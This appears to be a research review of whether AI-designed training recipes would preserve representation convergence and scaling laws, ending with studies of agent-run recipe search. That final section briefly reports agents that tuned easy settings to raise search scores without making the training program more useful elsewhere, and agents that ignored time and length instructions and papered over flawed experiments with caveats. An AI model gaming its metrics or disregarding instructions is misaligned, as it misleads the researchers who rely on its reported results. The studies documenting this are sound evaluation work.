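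The theoretical argument also has conditions that a new recipe could break. It concerns idealized contrastive learners, which learn to distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. The similarity that such a learner assigns to observations a and b approaches log[P(a|b)/P(a)] plus a constant. The log ratio measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, these frequencies would be the same for images and text, and so would the similarities. Real captions are incomplete, however, and the argument does not cover every training loss.

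Huh and colleagues acknowledge that representations may also converge because human researchers share preferences and hardware that lead them to similar designs. An AI-run search might not follow those preferences, though it would probably use the same hardware.

### Local and global agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that wider layers can have higher CKA by chance. A standard formula gives the expected CKA for n randomly matched inputs as √(d_A d_B)/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the two layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their representations spread. With 1,024 inputs, the expected CKA is about 0.20 if both layers have an effective dimension of 200, and 0.39 if both have 400. The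 expected neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors compared, and doesn't depend on the dimension.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 such pairs, and so 576 chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recomputed the best score each time. They took the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold, τ, and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this calibration cut the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the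 distances between them.

This weakens only part of the original evidence, because Huh's group used neighbor overlap for its main results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes the group as finding only a "very weak trend" with CKA. The paper also offers an explanation for why models agree more locally than globally. If models learn the same attributes of objects, such as "furry" or "four-legged", but weight them differently, objects that share many attributes will be neighbors in every model, while the distances between objects will vary. In the paper's experiments, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. If that also holds across recipes, models trained with a new recipe would differ most from familiar ones on inputs rare in the training data.

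In an October 2026 reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues dispute the evidence against global convergence. They argue that the calibration can remove a real trend, because the layer pair with the best score may not be the one with the highest chance level. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum sets the threshold near 0.40 and gives a score of about 0.17, while calibrating the best pair by itself would give 0.44. If the highest chance level grows faster than the best score as models get larger, calibrating the maximum can flatten or reverse a rising trend.

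Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The numbers below are rank correlations between model size and the highest CKA with a vision model, where 1 means that CKA rises with every increase in size:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

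With the layer chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. Global convergence is therefore still an open question, and the reply does not establish it because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each. Results can also depend on how researchers prepare the representations. For BLOOMZ at mid-depth, a different normalization reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbor overlap.

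Overlap also depends on the size of the test set. When Shi and colleagues increased it from 256 to 16,384 images while keeping k at 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. An image's ten nearest neighbors are much closer matches in a larger set, so the drop shows that vision and language models agreed mostly on coarse distinctions. Overlap hardly changed for Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which means that models from the same recipe also agreed on fine distinctions.

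### Untrained models and failed problems

Similar representations may also come from a shared architecture rather than from what the models learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. On two measures, training made the models less alike. Average CKA across fourteen models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, while neighbor overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435.

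Other studies found the opposite. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained image encoders were 30 to 100 times more similar than untrained ones. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. Their neighbor overlap was higher when trained (0.18 to 0.30) than when untrained (0.05 to 0.06), but their CKA was lower (near zero, versus above 0.8). He attributes the low CKA to a few very large activations that dominate the trained models' scores. Such activations cannot fully explain Usama and Chang's result, because neighbor overlap also fell in their study. Untrained models may be alike mainly when their architectures are similar, since Usama and Chang's models all had similar architectures, while Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 use different kinds of attention.

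Usama and Chang also found that models' representations were more similar on problems that most models failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. This fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which attributes similarity to models capturing reality well. But the pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the difference was negligible on common-sense problems. When the four subjects are weighted equally, the gap is only about 0.02.

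The stage of processing made a much larger difference. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models therefore represented the questions similarly but differed much more in the layers that produce the answers.

### Architecture and training organization

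Cárdenas Piepereit compared four language models to see whether architecture or the organization that trained them better predicted how similar their representations were. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process each token using only the text before it, while FLAN-T5's encoder uses the text on both sides. Architecture was the better predictor as measured by CKA, which in the middle layers was 0.16 to 0.42 among the first three models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Neighbor overlap gave no clear answer because the ranges for the same two comparisons, 0.19 to 0.43 and 0.10 to 0.40, were largely the same.

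This is weak evidence that the organization matters little, because no two of the four models came from the same organization. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so architecture may not explain its low scores. Still, the practical difference was large. A small network that translated one model's internal states into another's identified the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases for the three similar models, but in only 5%, the chance rate, for FLAN-T5. Inserting the translated states into the receiving model as it generated text had a significant effect in only one of three pairs.

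Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, found a similar divide in models that predict how a simulated environment will change. The models used the same type of predictor but different fixed image encoders. Predictors with transformer encoders became more similar to a reference model during training in most environments, while the one with a convolutional encoder (ResNet) did not. The ResNet model also performed much worse, succeeding in 26% of trials on a pushing task, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. Its representations could therefore differ because it performed poorly rather than because of its architecture, which would fit the Platonic hypothesis.

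### Identical outputs from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs look identical. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so a single picture can show its output for every possible input, and each hidden unit's values can be pictured in the same way. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had evolved such networks by repeatedly choosing images they liked, while an algorithm randomly changed the weights and connections. One of these networks produces a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with an equivalent architecture and random initial weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull.

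In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained with SGD, the two halves become symmetric only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation a "fractured entangled representation" because the network computes one regularity in several separate places and mixes features that should be independent. They found the same contrast for two other images.

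This is clear evidence that networks with the same output can have different internal representations, but it does not show that SGD caused the difference, because evolution had no fixed target and drew on many human choices, while SGD had to copy a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues expect other optimizers to produce fractured representations too when they pursue a single fixed objective. An AI-designed optimizer that minimizes an ordinary loss might therefore have the same problem. The evidence of fractured representations in large models is much weaker. In one example, GPT-3, an early language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials but got the same sum wrong in three trials with chickens, ducks and geese.

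Shi and colleagues show that weight decay, a routine training setting, can affect the representations in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Doubling one internal feature and halving the weights applied to it leaves the output unchanged but alters the distances between the inputs' representations. Without weight decay, the random starting weights determined which of these equivalent versions the network learned. At each finite amount of data, none of the 48 pairs of runs matched closely on neighbors or distances. With weight decay, runs matched reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. The effect was weaker in image classifiers, where all 96 pairs of runs matched on neighbors even without weight decay, given enough data.

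In an idealized model with two contrastive losses, Shi and colleagues proved that if one loss gives a squared distance D between two inputs, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a fixed setting. Larger distances remain larger, so with enough data both losses give the same neighbors, but the distances never match. A loss can also be designed to make models less similar. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained with an extra loss term to lower their CKA with one another, and their CKA did end up low. This would count against the Platonic hypothesis only if those models also predicted text as well as ordinary ones.

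### Optimizers and search-designed architectures

Researchers have tested whether representations converge across data and modality with many models and several measures, and local agreement has held up well. They have tested convergence across optimizers much less. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that large models tend to learn similar representations despite different random seeds, and sometimes despite different widths, architectures, data or objectives. It does not list optimizers, and it leaves open in what sense these representations are similar.

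Small experiments suggest that the choice of optimizer could affect internal representations, although Shampoo and simplified Muon changed their dimension in opposite directions. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) compares Adam with Muon in small networks for 3D shapes and molecules, and examines whether the choice affects the structure of their representations. On one set of shapes, all three architectures were more accurate when trained with Muon, so any difference in representations there could come from better performance as well as from the optimizer's implicit bias.

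The closest evidence on architectures found by automated search comes from the comparisons with FLAN-T5 and ResNet. It suggests that a modified transformer would probably keep much of the familiar structure, but that a design without the usual attention might not. This is tentative, because neither comparison separates architecture from other differences between the models.

Researchers could directly test whether the optimizer affects representations as well as predictions by training language models with different optimizers and stopping them at equal loss. They would compare neighbor overlap between optimizers with the overlap between random seeds, using increasingly large test sets that include rare inputs. If, as the test set grew, overlap stayed steady between seeds but fell between optimizers, the optimizers would be producing the same coarse groupings with different fine structure.

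## Which regularities survived earlier changes of method

Past changes of method also help test which regularities depend on the recipe, because researchers could measure the same regularity before and after each change. Four changes are well documented. Transformers replaced convolutional and recurrent networks in most areas. Self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of its data from the rest, largely replaced training on human labels. Developers moved from many passes over a small dataset to a single pass over web text, and they later added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. These changes overlapped, so it is often hard to tell which one altered a regularity.

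| Regularity under the older method | Change of method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls as a power of scale | Recurrent and convolutional networks to transformers | Kept with new numbers |
| The best model size follows a power law | Recurrent and convolutional networks to transformers | Kept with new numbers |
| Image classification improves smoothly with scale | Human labels to self-supervised pretraining | Kept with new numbers |
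| L2 penalties, very high learning rates and small batches help | Many passes to one pass | Lost |
| The better method in small tests is better at large scale | Small datasets to web-scale training | Lost as a general rule |
| More compute brings predictable gains | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Kept for stable recipes |
| One power law covers most of the training curve | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Lost |

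### Power laws before and after transformers

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls with data before transformers became standard. They trained networks on random subsets of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each subset. Error fell as a power of the number of examples in all four areas they tested:

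| Task | Network | Exponent | Cut in error per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Recurrent, with attention | 0.128 (projected) | 8% |
| Predicting words | Two recurrent designs | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent | 0.094 to 0.095 | 6% |
| Classifying images | Convolutional | 0.309 | 19% |
| Recognizing speech | Two recurrent designs | 0.299 | 19% |

Changing the network or the optimizer hardly affected these exponents. The two word-prediction architectures had nearly identical exponents, as did the two speech architectures. In the character test, Adam lowered the error by about 5% compared with SGD, but the exponents were 0.095 and 0.094. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent. Later researchers found architectures that scaled much worse, but competitive ones usually had similar exponents.

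The power law also held for transformers. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained them on images, video, image-caption pairs and mathematics problems. In each area, the reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. For images, the exponent was 0.19 at a resolution of 8 × 8 pixels, 0.16 at 16 × 16 and 0.10 at 32 × 32. The recipe was nearly the same at each resolution, so this difference probably comes from the data. These exponents are not directly comparable with those of Hestness and colleagues, which relate loss to the amount of data rather than compute and come from fits without a term for irreducible loss.

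In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the best loss and the best model size for ordinary next-token models still followed approximate power laws in compute. But the slopes differ between experimental settings, so the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

The relation between model size and data also kept its form, but its exponent changed a lot. In the 2017 word-prediction tests, the best model size grew as D^0.69, where D is the amount of data. Henighan and colleagues recommended a rule equivalent to D^2.5, and Hoffmann's group later found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Doubling the data meant 1.6 times as many parameters under the first rule, 5.7 times under the second and 2 times under the third. Part of the difference arises because the 2017 team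 looked for the size that best fit a fixed dataset, while the later teams looked for the best use of a fixed compute budget.

The second rule may be less universal than it first appeared. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute^0.64 to compute^0.75 for every kind of data they tested, and called the exponent nearly universal. Kaplan's similar exponent for language later fell to about 0.5 when other researchers corrected the parameter counts and the tuning. If the image and video experiments had the same problems, their exponents agreed partly because they were measured in the same way.

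Smooth improvement also survived the move away from human labels. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image-generation models to classify ImageNet photographs. The classification loss fell as a power of model size, and it kept falling even for models whose image-generation loss had almost reached its floor. Larger models can therefore keep improving on another task when the pretraining curve is nearly flat. On mathematics problems harder than those in training, however, larger models did better only to the extent that they did better on the training distribution.

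### Regularization advice that failed in single-pass training

Regularization discourages a network from fitting accidental features of its training data. Much older advice about training was really advice about regularization. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, tested three such recommendations on image classifiers that saw their data many times and on language models that saw theirs once:

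| Advice | Image classifiers, many passes | Language models, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Add an L2 penalty on the weights | Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 76.4% | Loss barely changed (2.980 to 2.975) |
| Use nearly the highest stable learning rate | Best results near that limit | Best results far below it |
| Use small batches | Lower test error | Both very small and very large batches did worse |

The advice failed because overfitting, the problem it addressed, had disappeared. A language model that sees each text once has little chance to memorize it, so its training and test losses stay close together. Xiao found that they stayed close as compute grew 250,000-fold.

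Weight decay still helped after the transition, lowering the loss from 2.980 to 2.952. Under Adam, it differs from an L2 penalty because it shrinks the weights directly, whereas Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Weight decay is usually explained as a way to prevent overfitting, but there was no overfitting to prevent here, so it must have helped in some other way.

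### Method rankings that flip with scale

If a better architecture or optimizer only shifts the curve, the best method on a small dataset will also be the best on a large one. Hestness and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2017 and suggested that researchers or automated search systems could explore architectures on small datasets. They cautioned that the datasets must be large enough for the power law to hold.

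Xiao describes three cases in which the conclusion fails, which he calls scaling law crossovers. In one, models trained with a constant learning rate did about as well as models whose rate was reduced in proportion to width, up to a width of 1,024, but did increasingly worse beyond that. In another, constant weight decay worked better than reducing it with width in small models, but worse in large ones. Both crossovers came from the rule for adjusting a setting as models grow, which researchers cannot evaluate by testing at a single size.

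The third case has no known cause. Xiao combined a different activation function, wider feed-forward layers, four times the weight decay, and gradients rescaled to a standard size. The combination beat the baseline in small models but lost to it above roughly 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Scaling laws fitted to each recipe, using runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, predicted a crossover at 4 to 5 × 10²¹, more than ten times too high. A team that relied on them would have chosen the wrong recipe for any run between the actual and predicted crossovers.

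Small-scale tests are still useful for some choices. Dataset rankings stayed fairly stable across scales in the DataComp-LM experiments, but the Evolved Transformer lost its early lead. Researchers therefore have to check whether rankings are stable across scales for each kind of change.

### Regularization returns when data runs short

Compute for pretraining has been growing much faster than the supply of web text, so developers may have to return to repeating their data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied this in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* by limiting training data to 200 million tokens but not limiting compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

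They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual 0.1. Loss then fell steadily with size, as the theory of double descent predicts for a well-tuned penalty:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent of 1.02 is about three times the one for Chinchilla, so the power law survived this change of conditions with a very different number. It rests on only four model sizes, however, which is few for a formula with three constants.

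The constant 3.43 is the asymptote, the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on this data. Kim and colleagues lowered it further with ensembling, an old technique in which several separately trained models combine their predictions:

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, best model | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
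| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17, but that multiple depends on extrapolating to infinite compute. The best ensemble actually built, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard recipe given 3.75 times as much data. The gain does not require a huge final model, since a single 300-million-parameter model trained on the outputs of an eight-model ensemble kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

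The data exponent hardly changed, staying between 0.23 and 0.24 for every recipe across datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Stronger regularization and ensembling therefore seem to have lowered the coefficient, which would reduce the data needed by about the same factor at any scale. But each fit uses four dataset sizes, and some of the points are themselves extrapolations, so a modest difference in exponent could have gone undetected.

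Later studies support the main result and show when it applies. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget when models saw their data once. When models repeated a set of only 250 million unique tokens, 1.0 gave the lower loss above about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size also matters, and suggests that its conclusions could change for mixture-of-experts models.

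Strong weight decay also reversed a ranking of methods. Earlier studies had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, beat next-token models when data is scarce. Those studies had trained both kinds with a weight decay of 0.1. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) raised it for both, and on 100 million tokens the next-token model did better, with a loss of 3.42 compared with 3.48 for the diffusion model. Random masking had apparently been acting as a regularizer that the next-token models lacked.

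### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems replaced a loss with a pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct. In the largest published study of how this pass rate scales, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

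Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the S-shaped curve is. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

An S-curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but left the S-curve's at 0.645.

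Pretraining's power law partly survives in the S-curve. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve reduces to A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B, a power law that approaches a ceiling much as pretraining loss approaches a floor. The power law fails mainly in the earlier part of the curve, where most runs end. But with the fitted B of about 1.7, each doubling of compute late in the run removes roughly 70% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, compared with about a tenth of the reducible loss in pretraining, so further gains soon have to come from a higher ceiling.

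The ceiling depends on the recipe as well as the model. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's final scores at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing that change from the finished recipe made little difference at this model size, so the effect of one choice depends on the others. Smaller batches looked better early on but had a lower ceiling, while letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues could often identify the better option by fitting curves to early results, but only after excluding about the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

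Even the shape of the curve is uncertain in shorter runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted 200 steps of training almost perfectly. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while one trained on mathematics and code leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds that the S-curve is shallow near both ends, so two models can appear to improve at different rates only because they are at different points on it.

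Outside language, predictability depends on how researchers measure performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game score extrapolated poorly, so they also gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, counting a win for whichever agent scored higher in the same game setup. Elo rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. At 100 times the compute of the runs used for the fit, the predicted rating was about 80 points too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in win rate.

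In Craftax, too, more compute did not always favor larger models. A larger model led at 10¹⁴ operations, fell behind a smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were replacing one skill, fighting, with a more rewarding one, entering a dungeon. Replacing a skill needs less extra capacity than adding one, and the smaller model could train on more experience with the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law covers all environments, though they tested only one learning algorithm.

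### Survivorship in the record

Researchers tend to keep and publish recipes that scale smoothly, and to use them for larger runs, so the historical record may make smooth scaling look more general than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 recipes, finds that three scale smoothly, and uses one of those for its large run. Outsiders who see only the large run will conclude that scaling is smooth, although 17 of the 20 recipes did not scale smoothly.

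Several of the studies describe this kind of selection openly. When Hestness and colleagues' language models began to depart from the power law on larger datasets, the researchers tuned them further, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the power law partly a target of the tuning. Khatri and colleagues looked for recipes that scale predictably. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and many alternatives leveled off early or got worse with more compute. Selection can also happen during the analysis. Kim and colleagues point out that an earlier scaling law for repeated data, which implied that more passes never hurt, was fitted without most of the runs that had overfitted.

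Whole fields may be missing from the record in the same way. *The Fickleness of Scaling Laws*, an essay by the investment firm Compound, argues that scaling has been robust enough to transform an industry only in language and image generation. Its examples include protein and DNA models with 15 to 100 billion parameters that did worse than models with 30 to 100 million, and models of cells that rarely beat simple linear methods. The firm invests in companies in these areas, and the essay attributes most of the failures to poor data, so it is weak evidence about recipes. But it does suggest that a familiar recipe does not guarantee smooth scaling on new data.

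Survivorship bias cannot fully explain why smooth scaling persisted across changes of method. After each major change, researchers found recipes that scaled smoothly, which would be unlikely if such recipes were extremely rare. Selection after the fact also cannot produce a correct forecast registered in advance, like Marin's. But people had already tuned these recipes and chosen them for scaling well, so their success is weak evidence about recipes that nobody has screened this way. To estimate how common smooth scaling is, researchers would have to draw recipes at random from a defined set, train each at several sizes, and report every result, including the runs they would normally abandon.

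## What AI-run recipe search finds and how selection skews it

Selection affects which human-designed recipes become known, and AI-run recipe search strengthens this effect because agents test hundreds or thousands of recipes and report the best one. In 2026, such searches improved many small-scale recipes, mostly by combining techniques people had already published. The measured gains tend to overstate the true gains, and they are poor evidence about whether a new recipe scales differently from the old one.

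### The search loop

Many of these systems follow a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as a prototype called autoresearch. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes the loop. An agent reads a training script and the results of earlier experiments, then edits the script. The edited script trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the edit if the model's loss on held-out text is the lowest so far, and otherwise restores the previous version. The agent can run about 100 experiments in one night.

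The usual measure is bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes of text. Unlike loss per token, it doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens, so an agent cannot lower it just by making the tokens shorter.

Later systems use several agents and a shared record of results. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the architecture. On one task, agents that could read the record found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents without it found three. Much of the benefit was practical, since 19% of trials exceeded a time limit when agents had the record, compared with 61.5% when they didn't. Across the three main searches, only 45 of 1,197 trials produced an improvement that the system kept.

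*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) has an agent propose a separate optimizer, learning rate and schedule for each architecture. This could avoid a weakness of Tay's comparison, which used nearly the same recipe for all ten architectures.

### New settings

The simplest discoveries are new values for existing settings. In Jain's main search, the agent raised Muon's learning rate by 40%, cut AdamW's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.04, increased the number of layers from 12 to 14, and relaxed a limit on gradient size during early training. It also added a known method of normalizing attention. Jain and colleagues report that the loss fell from 2.847 to 2.681 bits per byte in 101 experiments. These results are hard to trust because the paper lists "Claude AI" as an author and describes fine-tuning an Anthropic model whose weights are not public. Its losses are also more than twice those that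 other teams report for similar models.

Agents may focus on settings because these are easy to improve. In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents spent much of their search tuning settings such as the learning rate. This raised scores on the search task without making the training program more useful elsewhere, so the team let the evaluator choose those settings.

Searches over later training stages also mostly involve choosing among existing options. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had agents assemble a menu of datasets, processing methods, mixing ratios and training settings, then search for good combinations. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached an average score of 41.1, compared with 15.4 for the best rival automated method. With 4 billion parameters, the scores were 53.8 and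 40.8. These averages cover the same six benchmarks used to choose the recipes, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

### New combinations of known parts

Most of the larger gains in pretraining came from combining changes. Ning's agents did best on NanoChat, Karpathy's open code for training small language models, where they raised an average score over 22 standard tests from 0.162 to 0.224. One agent noticed that part of the attention computation used slow code, and changed the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use a faster routine. Other agents then used the saved time to train on more text. A single trial that increased the amount of text accounts for more than half of the total gain, so the recipe improved mainly by fitting more training into the time limit. On the other two tasks, the agents lowered the loss by 0.81% and the training time by 4.59%. Ning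 and colleagues conclude that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the transformer was.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a stronger result on Karpathy's autoresearch task, where the company's system reached 0.9109 bits per byte. The best solution from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of agents reached 0.9372. The new recipe reached a fixed loss about 1.3 times faster. It combined changes to the architecture, attention, optimizer, weight-decay schedule and loss, and no single change explains the gain. In a second test, the system started from a plain transformer with AdamW and lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344. Recursive cautions that the system may not have rediscovered public techniques independently, because its underlying language models may have learned them in training.

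Optimizer searches also built on Muon. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents write optimizers in a small programming language made of standard operations. The best one, RS-MR, normalizes each row of the averaged gradient, takes Muon's step, and then shrinks the step for parts of the matrix where that step disagrees with the current gradient. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, its final loss was 0.57% below Muon's. Qiu estimates that a 2% change in loss can correspond to 40% in compute, which would make this improvement equivalent to roughly a tenth of the compute.

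However, the baselines in this test look weak. AdamW's loss was 12% above Muon's, but Muon's usual advantage would produce a gap of only about 2%. If AdamW was badly tuned, Muon may have been too, and better tuning could remove RS-MR's small lead.

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched over arrangements of known building blocks, including attention and Mamba layers. Eleven agents had 24 hours to test models with millions of parameters, and the team then enlarged the best designs to as many as 3 billion. The search produced 14 architectures, and two of them, at 1 billion parameters, improved accuracy on practical tasks by 2.4% and 3.8% over Meta's Llama 3.2 design. Gains at that size are better evidence than gains measured only on the small search models, but the designs still consist of familiar layers in a new order.

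### New mechanisms

The clearest new mechanisms speed up the arithmetic. Chen's agents optimized fine-tuning for particular models and chips, and invented ways to compute gradients with four-bit and eight-bit numbers. One of these reorders the values before rounding them to four bits. Combined with many known techniques, these inventions made training 3.8 to 14.1 times faster than tuned standard code in the main tests. The 14.1x speedup fell to 3.5x when the comparison was with a more efficient existing training program.

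These mechanisms mostly reduce the time per step, and the evaluator accepted an edit only if the final quality stayed close to that of the standard program, so they give little reason to expect different scaling laws. One edit did change what the model learned from, by adding a loss on the prompt tokens as well as the answer tokens. This made each step slower, but training reached the target in fewer steps.

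Pepe's group also asked 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms. On two tests with long inputs, the resulting models came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs but did not beat them. One of Recursive's biggest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent tokens, which might count as a new mechanism, although it extends a feature already in the starting recipe.

### Where agents fall short as researchers

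Success on these tasks doesn't establish that agents can find a different kind of recipe, since that may require deciding what to measure as well as improving a given number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this broader skill in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

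The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They spent less than half of the $3,000 and ignored instructions about time and paper length. A repeat of one task with another company's model and software showed nearly all the same failures.

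This is direct evidence about judgment, but it comes from only two questions, neither about pretraining recipes. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

On a narrower task, judgment clearly improved between models. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on an optimizer contest, in which participants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The best run with Claude Opus 4.8, the model Kirgis's group mainly used, closed 39% of the gap between a tuned baseline and the human record. The best run with the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. The strongest models repeated borderline experiments, retested old failures after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable also tested pairs of changes that were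 harmful separately but useful together, which a search that keeps only immediate improvements would miss.

### The best of a thousand candidates

Even an agent with good judgment gets noisy measurements. Suppose a search tests 1,000 recipes whose true gains over the baseline average zero, with a standard deviation of 1%. Each measurement adds random error from the starting weights and the order of the data, also with a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors are independent of the true gains, their variances add, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41%.

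The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning recipe's measured gain is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41%, or 4.6%. True gains and errors contribute equally to the variation, so on average half of the winner's measured gain, about 2.3%, is real. The truly best recipe has a gain of about 3.2%, but the search will often miss it.

The overstatement depends on how the spread of true gains compares with the noise:

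| Spread of true gains | Noise | Winner's measured gain | Winner's expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
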